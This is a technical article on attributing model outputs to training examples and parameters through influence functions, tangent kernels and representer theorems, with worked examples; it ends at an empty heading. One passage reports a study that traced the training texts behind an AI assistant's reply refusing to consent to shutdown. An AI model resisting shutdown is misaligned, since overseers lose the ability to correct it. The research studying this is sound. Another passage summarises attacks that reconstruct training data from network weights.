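# Kernel and representer views of attribution: scoring training examples and model components with gradient inner products

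## Attribution, gradients and kernels: the background

Attribution in machine learning assigns scores to the things that one output of a trained model depended on. *Data attribution* scores the training examples, to estimate how the output would have differed if the model had learned from different data. *Component attribution* scores parts of the trained network, such as single weights, neurons, attention heads (the units of a language model that move information between words) or whole layers, to estimate what each part contributes when the network computes the output. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, put both into one framework and argue that the two share most of their techniques.

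*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) gives an example of data attribution. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, to predict whether a patient would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so three of the remaining four had been, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The model's coefficients did little to explain these errors, since 14 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. Scoring the training examples by influence worked much better. For one misclassified child, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

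Causal tracing is one method of component attribution. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". As Zhang and colleagues describe the method, a researcher runs the model three times: once normally, once with noise that makes it answer incorrectly, and once with the same noise but with one component's activation reset to its value from the first run. If resetting a layer's activation makes the model answer "Paris" again, that layer gets a high score.

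Both kinds of score often stand for the effect of removing something, which can be done in two ways. *Removal with retraining* means deleting an example or a component and fitting the model again. *Ablation* means switching off a component of the trained model and leaving everything else unchanged. The results can differ greatly. If a network relies on one neuron to detect negation, ablating that neuron will damage every output that depends on negation, but retraining without it may change almost nothing, because other neurons can learn to detect negation instead. Component attribution mostly uses ablation and similar interventions at test time. A training example can't be switched off in a trained model, so the natural standard for data is removal with retraining, which requires training a new model for each deleted example. Many data attribution methods try to predict the result of retraining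 without doing it.

### Outputs and their gradients

Every attribution score is defined relative to a number computed from the model. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a data attribution method of the same name, calls the rule that produces this number the *model output function*. It takes an input $x$ and the parameters $\theta$ and returns one real number, $f(x;\theta)$, such as a logit (the raw score for a class, before conversion to a probability), the log-odds of the correct answer, or the loss. A data attribution method assigns each of the $n$ training examples a real number, its *data score*, for that output. The user chooses $f$, and the ranking of examples may change with that choice.

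The *per-example gradient* $g(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$ is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to every parameter, for one input. The *gradient inner product* of two inputs multiplies their derivatives parameter by parameter and adds up the results:

$$g(x)^\top g(x')=\sum_p \frac{\partial f(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x';\theta)}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

Some methods put a matrix between the two gradients, which weights the directions in parameter space unequally.

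The link between this product and training takes one line. Let the network take a gradient-descent step of size $\eta$ on a training example $x'$, and let $\ell'$ be the derivative of that example's loss with respect to $f(x';\theta)$. The chain rule gives a parameter change of $-\eta\,\ell' g(x')$, and so

$$f(x;\theta_{\text{new}})-f(x;\theta)\;\approx\; g(x)^\top(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta)\;=\;-\eta\,\ell'\,g(x)^\top g(x').$$

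The step moves the parameters in a direction that improves the output at $x'$. If the output at $x$ is sensitive to the same parameters in the same direction, it moves too. If the two gradients are perpendicular, the output at $x$ does not change, and if they point in opposite directions, it moves the other way.

A model with two weights illustrates this. Suppose $f(x;\theta)=\theta^\top x$, so that the gradient with respect to the weights is the input, and both weights start at zero. The loss is half the squared error. One gradient step of size 0.1 on the input $(1,2)$ with target 1 changes the weights to $(0.1, 0.2)$. The output at $(1,2)$ rises to 0.5. The output at $(2,1)$, whose inner product with the training input is 4, rises to 0.4, and the output at $(2,-1)$, whose inner product is 0, stays at 0. The inner products give these changes exactly because the model is linear. For a neural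 network they give a good approximation only for small steps, because the gradients change as the weights move.

### Kernels and the representer theorem

A *kernel* is a similarity measure that equals an inner product of feature vectors: $k(x,x')=\langle\Phi(x),\Phi(x')\rangle$, where $\Phi$ turns an input into its features. In *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008) explain that a kernel method can be linear in the features, which makes it easy to analyze, but nonlinear in the inputs. If the method uses only kernel values, it never has to compute the features, even if there are infinitely many. The kernel values for all pairs of the $n$ training inputs form the $n\times n$ Gram matrix $K$.

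Each kernel defines a space of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. It contains the weighted sums $\sum_i\alpha_i k(x_i,\cdot)$ and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$, and penalizing this norm during fitting favors simpler functions. For any function $f$ in the space, $f(x)$ equals the inner product of $f$ with $k(x,\cdot)$, a property that matters below.

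The classical *representer theorem* goes back to Kimeldorf and Wahba (1971), in *Some results on Tchebycheffian spline functions and stochastic processes*. Take the function in the space that minimizes training loss plus a penalty on the norm,

$$\min_{f}\;\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i\big(f(x_i)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert f\rVert^2 .$$

Then the minimizer is a weighted sum of kernel evaluations at the training points:

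$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x).$$

*A Generalized Representer Theorem* (Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola, 2001) extended the result to a larger class of penalties and losses. *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* (2009) states the theorem for any criterion that depends on $f$ only through its values at the training points and its norm, and that increases strictly with the norm.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents the proof as a projection. Any candidate function can be split into a part inside the span of the training points' kernel functions and a part perpendicular to it. By the property above, the perpendicular part is zero at every training point, so it adds to the norm without reducing the loss. The best function therefore has no perpendicular part, and a search over a possibly infinite-dimensional space reduces to finding $n$ numbers.

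For convex, differentiable losses, the version of the theorem in *Density Estimation in Infinite Dimensional Exponential Families* (2013) implies that the coefficients are $\alpha_i=-\ell_i'/\lambda$, where $\ell_i'$ is the derivative of the loss at the fitted prediction. The coefficient is therefore near zero for an example that the model fits almost perfectly and large for one it fits badly.

This sum is, in a sense, already a data attribution, with the term $\alpha_i k(x_i,x)$ as example $i$'s share of the prediction. But an example's share differs from the effect of removing it. Suppose we fit the earlier two-weight model, with the ordinary dot product as its kernel, to two identical copies of the example $(1,2)$ with target 1 and $\lambda=1$. The prediction at $(2,1)$ is $8/11$, about 0.73, and each copy's share is about 0.36. If we delete one copy and refit, the prediction falls by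 only 0.06, to 0.67, because the remaining copy's coefficient grows. Someone who wants to know how much each example contributes to a prediction might reasonably use the share, but deciding whether to delete an example requires the effect of removal.

### The tangent kernel and linearization

The gradient inner product is a kernel whose feature vector is the per-example gradient. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced it under that name and proved that when a network is trained by gradient descent, the function it computes follows kernel gradient descent in function space. For a finite network, the kernel depends on the weights, so it is random at initialization and changes during training. The paper also showed that for fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, the kernel converges to a fixed, explicit kernel as the layers become infinitely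 wide, and stays constant throughout training. A common summary, as in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), is that a sufficiently wide network trains approximately like a kernel method.

Attribution methods study finite networks that have already been trained. In this setting, the *tangent kernel* (or empirical neural tangent kernel in the literature) is the inner product of per-example gradients at one fixed set of weights, usually the trained ones. The infinite-width theorem motivates its use but does not guarantee that the kernel at the end of training resembles the kernel at the start.

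The same gradients define the *linearization* of a network, its first-order Taylor expansion in the parameters around chosen weights $\theta_0$:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+g(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0),$$

with $g$ evaluated at $\theta_0$. This function is linear in $\theta$ but can still be highly nonlinear in $x$. Apart from the fixed first term it is a linear model on the features $g(x)$, and its kernel is the tangent kernel. Fit it with a penalty on $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, and the representer theorem applies to the second term. How much this says about the original network depends on how far the weights have to move.

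### Influence functions

Influence functions directly estimate the effect of removing a training example. They come from robust statistics, where Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) studied essentially the first derivative of an estimator with respect to the data distribution. Koh and Liang brought them into modern machine learning.

Let $J(\theta)$ be the average training loss plus any penalty term, $\theta^*$ its minimizer, and $H$ the Hessian of $J$ at $\theta^*$, meaning the matrix of second derivatives. Give training example $z_i$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that the objective becomes $J(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z_i;\theta)$. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum. To first order that condition reads $H\,\Delta\theta+\varepsilon\nabla L(z_i;\theta^*)=0$, which gives $\Delta\theta=-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta^*)$. Multiplying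 by the gradient of the output and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the *influence function*:

$$\mathcal I_f(z_i)=-\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta^*)^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta^*).$$

Deleting the example corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$, so the predicted change in output is $-\mathcal I_f(z_i)/n$. Conventions differ across papers, so anyone comparing scores should check them. Park and colleagues, for instance, write the same product without the minus sign.

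The test gradient on the left identifies the parameter directions that affect this output. The training-loss gradient on the right is the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. It equals $\ell_i'\,g(x_i)$ when the loss depends on the network only through $f$, so high-loss examples tend to have more influence. The inverse of the *curvature matrix* sits between the two gradients. Koh and Liang explain this matrix as the "resistance" of the other training points. If moving the parameters in some direction would raise the loss on many other examples, curvature in that direction is high and the influence shrinks. A single example can move the model a long way in directions that barely change the loss on the rest of the data.

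Koh and Liang tested whether both corrections are necessary, using a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the training-loss factor, the formula overestimated the influence of many examples. Without $H^{-1}$, it scored every training image with the test image's label as helpful and every other image as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. In fact, many harmful images had the same label as the test image.

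The formula is a derivative, so it only approximates the effect of deleting an example, which is a finite change. In the two-copy example, it predicts a drop of 0.03, but refitting gives a drop of 0.06. The error is large because the deletion removes half the data. With thousands of examples, it is usually much smaller. Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely for a logistic regression on 55,000 digit images.

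### Why the Gauss-Newton matrix replaces the Hessian

The derivation requires a unique minimum and an invertible $H$ with positive curvature in every direction. Neural networks rarely meet either condition. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) describe two problems in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. A network with more parameters than the data can determine has many equally good minima, so $H$ can be singular. Developers also usually stop training before the network reaches a minimum, and at that point $H$ may have negative eigenvalues, which would make the formula meaningless.

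For a loss that depends on one output $f$, and leaving out any penalty term, the Hessian splits in two:

$$H=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i \ell_i''\,g(x_i)g(x_i)^\top}_{G}\;+\;\frac1n\sum_i \ell_i'\,\nabla^2_\theta f(x_i;\theta).$$

The first part, $G$, is the *Gauss-Newton matrix*. (With several outputs it becomes $\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top H_{\hat y,i}J_i$, where $J_i$ holds the derivatives of all outputs and $H_{\hat y,i}$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs.) The second part contains the network's own curvature and causes the trouble. Dropping it amounts to linearizing the network, and leaves an influence formula made of per-example gradients and derivatives of the loss. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the outputs, so $\ell_i''$ and the eigenvalues of $G$ are never negative. Adding a small multiple of the identity, $G+\lambda I$, makes the matrix invertible.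 *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses this damped form, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the original form performs poorly in practice.

The replacement changes what the formula estimates, though. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) showed that the damped Gauss-Newton formula gives the first-order answer to a modified problem, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. This problem changes the loss on one example while keeping the network's weights and its predictions on the training set close to their current values. They deleted training examples one at a time and compared influence estimates with the actual changes in test loss, for five networks trained on handwritten digits. The estimates' correlation with the changes ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 when the networks were retrained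 from scratch, and from 0.81 to 0.99 under the modified problem.

Koh and Liang earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 between influence estimates and the results of retraining a small convolutional network. They continued training from the trained weights and looked only at the 100 most influential examples, whereas Bae and colleagues deleted examples at random. In the later study, correlations ranged from −0.28 to 0.51 even when retraining started from the trained weights. Bae and colleagues argue that the modified problem is good enough for finding influential or mislabeled examples. That seems right, but it is a poor substitute for the original problem when someone needs to know what a retrained model would do.

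Grosse and colleagues applied the damped formula to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One test case was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer, Hal, pleads with its crew to stay. They validated their estimates against the modified problem rather than against retraining, and they expect the method to miss large reorganizations of a network during training.

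## One table that gives both data scores and parameter scores

Influence functions need the inverse of a curvature matrix because they estimate how an output would change. If training included weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights), dividing up the output a model already gives is easier because it requires only gradients and loss derivatives. The same products of these give scores for both the training examples and the parameters.

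### The stationarity identity

Let training minimize the total loss plus an L2 penalty:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i\big(f(x_i;\theta)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

At a stationary point the gradient of $\mathcal L$ is zero. By the chain rule, this means $\sum_i\ell_i'\,g(x_i)+\lambda\theta=0$, and so

$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,g(x_i),\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{\ell_i'}{\lambda}.$$

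The trained weights are a weighted sum of the training examples' gradients. The coefficients have the same form as in the classical representer theorem, but this derivation only requires a point where the gradient is zero, not a convex loss or a global minimum.

The closest published form of the identity is in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023), a privacy paper that derives it to recover training images from a network's weights. The paper's equation lacks the minus sign in $\alpha_i$. This doesn't affect the reconstruction, which treats the coefficients as unknowns, but data scores computed from the formula as printed would all have the wrong sign.

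Using the mean loss in the objective multiplies $\alpha_i$ by $1/n$, and using the penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ multiplies it by $1/2$. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) applies the same argument to the last layer alone, and its theorem includes both factors. A classifier with several logits needs one coefficient for each example and class. For cross-entropy, the coefficient is $(1-p)/\lambda$ for the correct class and $-p/\lambda$ for each other class, where $p$ is the predicted probability of that class.

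### The contribution table

Now take a test input $x$ and multiply both sides of the identity by its gradient, parameter by parameter, without adding anything up. This gives the *contribution table*, with a row for each training example and a column for each parameter:

$$T_{ik}=\alpha_i\;\partial_k f(x_i)\;\partial_k f(x),$$

where $\partial_k$ is the derivative with respect to weight $\theta_k$. An entry is large if the example has a large coefficient and both outputs are sensitive to the weight.

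Adding up a row gives $\alpha_i\,g(x_i)^\top g(x)$, the example's coefficient times its tangent-kernel similarity to the test input. This is a data score of the kind that the literature calls a representer value. Adding up a column gives

$$\sum_i T_{ik}=\theta_k\,\partial_k f(x),$$

because the identity turns the weighted sum of training gradients back into the weight. This is a parameter score. To first order, it is how far the output would fall if someone set weight $k$ to zero and left the others alone. In a ReLU network the output is piecewise linear in any single weight, so the estimate is exact unless some neuron turns on or off along the way. To score a larger component, such as a neuron or a layer, add up the columns of its weights.

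Parameter scores take much less computation than data scores. The formula $\theta_k\,\partial_k f(x)$ requires one backward pass on the test input and no training data, whereas data scores require a gradient for every training example. Parameter scores are also defined for any network at any weights. Stationarity matters only for the claim that the table's rows and columns divide up the same total.

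With 50,000 examples and 10 million parameters, the table has 500 billion entries for a single test input, so it is rarely worth storing in full. In practice, people compute sums over rows, columns, or blocks, such as the block for one class of examples and one layer. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du et al., 2026) computes similar sums from a larger array that also has an axis for training steps.

### A worked example

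Ridge regression, a linear model with an L2 penalty, is simple enough to work out by hand. The model is $f(x;\theta)=\theta^\top x$ with two weights, trained to minimize half the squared error plus $\frac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, so $\lambda=1$. The two training examples are $(1,0)$ with label 1 and $(1,1)$ with label 2.

Setting the gradient to zero gives two equations, $3\theta_1+\theta_2=3$ and $\theta_1+2\theta_2=2$. The solution is $\theta=(0.8,\,0.6)$. The model predicts 0.8 for the first example and 1.4 for the second, so it falls short by 0.2 and 0.6. For this loss and penalty, those shortfalls are the coefficients $\alpha_i$. The gradient of a linear model is its input, and the identity checks out:

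$$0.2\,(1,0)+0.6\,(1,1)=(0.8,\,0.6).$$

For the test input $(1,2)$, multiply each term by 1 in the first column and by 2 in the second:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Data score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example (1,0), label 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Example (1,1), label 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Parameter score | 0.8 | 1.2 | **2.0** |

The grand total equals the prediction, $0.8\cdot1+0.6\cdot2=2.0$. The second example accounts for 90% of it. The first contributes nothing through weight 2, because its second feature is zero. The two sets of scores don't determine this, because a table with rows $(0,\,0.2)$ and $(0.8,\,1.0)$ would have the same row and column sums.

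### When the table adds up to the prediction

The grand total is always $\theta^\top g(x)$, which equals the prediction for a linear model. A neural network's prediction usually differs from this total, although the two are proportional for one large class of networks.

A network is *homogeneous* of degree $L$ if multiplying all its weights by $c>0$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, point out that fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without biases have this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions then gives the total. Differentiate $f(x;c\theta)=c^L f(x;\theta)$ with respect to $c$, and set $c=1$:

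$$\theta^\top g(x)=L\,f(x;\theta).$$

The entries in a three-layer network's table therefore add up to three times its prediction. Here $L$ is the number of layers of weights. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) has $L+1$ in the same formula because it counts layers differently.

A network with two weights and one hidden neuron shows where the factor comes from. Let $f(x)=a\cdot\max(0,wx)$ with $a=2$, $w=3$ and $x=1$, so the output is 6. The parameter score of $a$ is $2\cdot3=6$, and the score of $w$ is $3\cdot2=6$. Each score is correct, since setting either weight to zero reduces the output from 6 to 0. The scores add up to 12, twice the output, because the output depends on both weights and each score counts all of it.

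The same thing happens to whole layers. Lyu and Li note that a convolutional network without biases is homogeneous of degree 1 in each layer's weights separately. By Euler's theorem, the parameter scores within each layer add up to $f(x)$. Every layer therefore gets the same score, so this method cannot rank layers in such a network. It can still rank the neurons or weights within a layer.

Dividing all entries by $L$ makes the table add up to the prediction, and the data scores become a kernel expansion:

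$$f(x)=\frac1L\sum_i\alpha_i\,g(x_i)^\top g(x).$$

*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) combined weight decay with Euler's theorem to obtain this result, a representer theorem with the tangent kernel at the end of training. But after the division, a parameter score no longer estimates the effect of zeroing a weight. Someone who needs both kinds of score can keep the original table for parameters and rescale only the data scores.

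Many modern networks are not homogeneous. Skip connections break the property, and so do biases anywhere but in the first layer. For a smooth network, Taylor's theorem gives

$$\theta^\top g(x)=f(x;\theta)-f(x;0)+R,$$

where $R$ collects the terms of second and higher order in the weights. There is no general reason for $R$ to be small. The expansion runs from the trained weights all the way to zero, and in the homogeneous case $R$ is $(L-1)f(x)$, which is already as large as the prediction for two layers. It costs only one backward pass to compute $\theta^\top g(x)$ and compare it with $f(x)$, and anyone who presents the scores as shares of a prediction should report both numbers.

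### What the identity assumes

The identity requires a stationary point, an L2 penalty on every weight, and a differentiable output. Real training runs can violate all three.

If the gradient of the objective is not quite zero, the identity has a leftover term:

$$\theta=\sum_i\alpha_i\,g(x_i)+\frac1\lambda\nabla\mathcal L(\theta).$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ can make this term large. With $\lambda=10^{-4}$, a remaining gradient of norm 0.001 leaves a gap of norm 10 between the weights and their reconstruction from the training examples. Whether the loss has stopped falling is therefore a poor test of whether the gap is small, and it is better to compute the gap and compare it with the norm of $\theta$. Adding the leftover term to the table as an extra row also makes the columns add up again and shows how much of the total is not attributed to any training example.

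Some networks have no suitable stationary point. If a normalization step directly follows a layer, rescaling that layer's weights leaves the output unchanged. The output is then homogeneous of degree 0 in those weights, so by Euler's theorem the weights are perpendicular to every per-example gradient. A nonzero vector can't be a weighted sum of vectors that are all perpendicular to it, so the identity fails for that layer however long training continues.

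Developers often exempt biases from weight decay. For an exempt parameter, stationarity implies only that $\sum_i\ell_i'\,\partial_k f(x_i)=0$, so its column sums to zero, whatever its value and however much the output depends on it. The identity can also fail because of the optimizer. AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, rescales the loss gradient separately for each weight but does not rescale the weight decay, as the decomposition by Eichin and colleagues makes explicit. If its updates converge, the weights balance the rescaled gradients, and the identity doesn't hold in its simple form.

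Differentiability is usually the mildest of these problems. A ReLU has a kink at zero, where its derivative is undefined. Lyu and Li handle this with Clarke's subdifferential, the set of all averages of the gradients found arbitrarily close to the kink. There, the identity holds for some member of this set, but not necessarily for the gradient a software library returns.

Small networks can come close enough to these conditions. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, applied stationarity to one weight matrix $W$ at a time. Multiplying the condition by $W^\top$ gives

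$$W^\top W=-\frac1{n\lambda}\sum_i(\nabla_h\ell_i)\,h(x_i)^\top,$$

where $h(x_i)$ is the layer's input for example $i$ and $\nabla_h\ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. They trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on handwritten digits and small photographs, with a weight decay of $10^{-4}$, until the networks fitted the data. The two sides were highly correlated in every layer. A correlation ignores overall scale, however, so this experiment supports the pattern of the weights more than the size of the coefficients.

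Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, trained a two-layer network with 5,000 hidden neurons on 300 images from two classes. A kernel predictor built from the tangent kernel at the end of training matched the network's test outputs well, but only when the network was trained with weight decay.

### Training without weight decay

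This failure is expected in theory. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) gives the output of a network trained by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) as an integral over the tangent kernels at every moment of training. A weighted sum of final kernel values can't always reproduce that output, because earlier kernels also contributed to it. Weight decay gradually erases the earlier contributions. The paper adds that regression with the final kernel often approximates the network well. However, the coefficients then come from fitting a new model, and no theorem guarantees that they are also the trained network's coefficients.

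There is an important exception. Lyu and Li studied homogeneous networks trained with logistic or similar losses and no penalty. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, its weights keep growing forever, so it never reaches a stationary point. Any direction that the weights approach, however, is that of a point satisfying the first-order optimality conditions (the KKT conditions) for the problem

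$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;\theta)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i,$$

with labels $y_i=\pm1$. One of these conditions is $\theta=\sum_i\mu_i y_i\,g(x_i)$ with $\mu_i\ge0$. This is the stationarity identity again, with $\alpha_i=\mu_i y_i$. Gradient descent behaves, in the long run, as if it had an L2 penalty. Only examples exactly on the margin, where $y_i f(x_i)=1$, can have nonzero coefficients, so most rows of the table may be empty.

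Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into an attack in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*. They started from random inputs and adjusted them, along with the coefficients, until the weighted sum of gradients matched the network's weights. They recovered all 20 training points, with some noise, from a network trained on points on a circle, and recognizable training images from classifiers trained on 500 images. These recoveries would be very hard to explain if the weights were far from satisfying the identity.

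The attack needed a million passes over the data and an unusually small initialization of the first layer. Buzaglo and colleagues found that weight decay removed the need for the small initialization and made the attack work on a convolutional network. They explain that with weight decay, a small gradient is enough for the identity to hold approximately, whereas without it a network can have a tiny gradient and still be far from the limiting direction. They also found that examples with a high loss were easier to recover, which is expected if the coefficients are proportional to the loss derivative. These results are a reason to prefer models trained with weight decay for attribution, and to distrust the table for an unpenalized network that has only reached a low loss.

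The identity does not determine which data a network learned from. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) shows how to replace each training point of a two-layer network with two points, shifted in opposite directions perpendicular to all the data, so that the new set satisfies the same conditions for the same weights. Even with the right examples, the coefficients may not be unique. If two examples are identical, moving part of one's coefficient to the other leaves $\theta$ unchanged. The formula $\alpha_i=-\ell_i'/\lambda$ gives them equal coefficients, which is sensible, but the trained weights alone do not determine that split.

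### Comparing examples and comparing parameters

The rows and columns of the table correspond to two matrices common in the attribution literature. Both are built from the $n\times P$ matrix $J$, whose rows are the training examples' gradients. The $n\times n$ matrix $JJ^\top$ compares examples, and its entries are the tangent-kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. The $P\times P$ matrix $J^\top J$ compares parameters, and its entry for two weights is large if changing either would move the same training outputs in the same direction.

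These matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If $JJ^\top u=su$ with $s\neq0$, multiplying by $J^\top$ gives $J^\top J(J^\top u)=s(J^\top u)$, so $J^\top u$ is an eigenvector of the other matrix with the same eigenvalue. The argument also works in reverse. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) used this fact to study the large matrix through the small one, and *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) identified the small one with the tangent kernel. In the ridge example,

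$$JJ^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^\top J=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and both have eigenvalues of about 2.62 and 0.38.

For squared error, $J^\top J$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix up to a factor of $n$, so it is the matrix that an influence function has to invert. The duality allows a choice of which matrix to invert:

$$(J^\top J+\lambda I)^{-1}J^\top=J^\top(JJ^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

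In the example, with the label vector $y=(1,2)$, multiplying the left side by $y$ gives the weights $(0.8,\,0.6)$. On the right, $(JJ^\top+I)^{-1}y$ gives the coefficients $(0.2,\,0.6)$, and multiplying them by $J^\top$ gives the same weights. With 50,000 examples and 10 million parameters, the matrix to invert has $10^{14}$ entries on the left and 2.5 billion on the right. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) uses the right side to compute influence functions without approximating the inverse. The method works only for networks that stay close to their linearization throughout training, and its matrix grows with the number of outputs as well as the number of examples.

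### A share is not the effect of a removal

As with the two identical examples earlier, a share differs from the effect of a removal. In the ridge model this holds for weights as well as for examples:

| Removed before refitting | Score in the table | Fall in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Example (1,0) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Example (1,1) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Weight 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Weight 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Without the first example, the model is no longer fitted to two conflicting labels, and the coefficient of the second example changes from 0.60 to 0.67. That example's data score rises from 1.8 to 2.0, which exactly replaces the missing 0.2. Sun and Valaee prove that, in general, removing an example from a linearized model cancels its own coefficient and also shifts the coefficients of the remaining examples, by an amount that depends on how their loss derivatives change. The table includes only the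 first effect.

Parameters behave the same way. Setting weight 1 to zero in the trained model lowers the prediction by exactly that weight's score, 0.8. Refitting the model without weight 1 leaves the prediction at 2.0, because weight 2 grows from 0.6 to 1.

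## Exact shares at the last layer: representer point selection

Many trained networks don't satisfy the stationarity identity. Yeh and colleagues get around this with *representer point selection*, which treats everything before the last layer as a fixed function that turns an input into features, and fits only the last layer with an L2 penalty. That problem is small and convex, so a computer can solve it almost exactly, and the data scores then add up to the refitted model's output.

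### The theorem

Let $h(x)$ be the features that enter the last layer and $w_j$ the last-layer weights for class $j$, so that the logit is $f_j(x)=w_j^\top h(x)$. Suppose the last-layer weights $W$ are at a stationary point of

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L_i+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2 .$$

Then every logit is a weighted sum of feature similarities:

$$f_j(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_{ij}\,h(x_i)^\top h(x),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial f_j(x_i)} .$$

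This follows from applying the stationarity argument to $w_j$ alone and taking the inner product with $h(x)$. The earlier layers can have any weights. The sum needs no correction for depth, because the logit is linear in the last-layer weights.

Because of the factor $1/(2\lambda n)$, a penalty of $\lambda$ here equals $2n\lambda$ in the convention of the contribution table. With 50,000 examples, 0.001 becomes 100, so copying a penalty from one formula into code written for the other can be a serious mistake. Appending a constant 1 to the features makes the bias an ordinary penalized weight. If the bias instead has no penalty, the shares add up to the logit minus the bias.

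Yeh and colleagues call examples with positive representer values *excitatory*, because they raise the logit, and those with negative values *inhibitory*. For a last layer fitted to labels with cross-entropy, the coefficient is positive for the example's own class and negative for every other class. ReLU features are never negative, so neither are their inner products. In such a network, every training image of a wolf is excitatory for "wolf" and every other image is inhibitory, so the sign only shows whether the image has that label, and any further information is in the size of the value.

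Inhibitory examples can help explain a model's mistakes. Yeh and colleagues examined a network that classified photographs of animals and mistook 12 of 181 antelopes in the test set for deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory for "antelope". These images showed antelopes next to another animal, such as an elephant or a zebra, but were labeled only as the other animal. Yeh and colleagues suggest removing such images or allowing several labels per image.

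### Refitting to labels or to the model's outputs

The method first stores every training example's features in one pass over the training set, then refits the last layer starting from its trained weights. Yeh and colleagues refit with gradient descent and a line search, or with L-BFGS (an optimizer that estimates curvature from past gradients), because ordinary training rarely gets close enough to a stationary point. The coefficients are then computed from the loss derivatives, and each test input requires only inner products.

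What should the refitted layer predict? For someone who is free to use the refitted model, the training labels are the obvious target. But if the task is to explain an existing network that was trained without the penalty, a refit to the labels may behave differently from that network, and its values would explain the wrong model. Yeh and colleagues therefore refit to the given network's own outputs, using the cross-entropy between its class probabilities and the refitted ones. The coefficient becomes

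$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{p_j^{\text{given}}(x_i)-p_j^{\text{refit}}(x_i)}{2\lambda n},$$

and the training label no longer appears in it.

A model with one feature and one weight shows how much this matters. Take two training examples with features 1 and 2 and labels 3 and 1, and half the squared error as the loss. Without a penalty, the best weight is 1, so the given model outputs 1 and 2. For a test input with feature 1, it predicts 1. Refitting with a penalty (in the contribution table's convention) gives these shares:

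| Refit to | Penalty $\lambda$ | Share of example 1 | Share of example 2 | Refitted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.1 | 20.20 | −19.22 | 0.98 |
| Labels | 10 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Model outputs | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Model outputs | 10 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

With the weak penalty, both refits are close to the given model, but the refit to labels divides large errors by a small $\lambda$, which produces two huge shares that nearly cancel. The refit to outputs gives moderate shares, but it would give the same shares if the labels had been 1 and 2, which the model fits perfectly. These shares show how the training examples' features can be combined to rebuild the model's output, but they don't show that the examples produced it.

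### What the original experiments support

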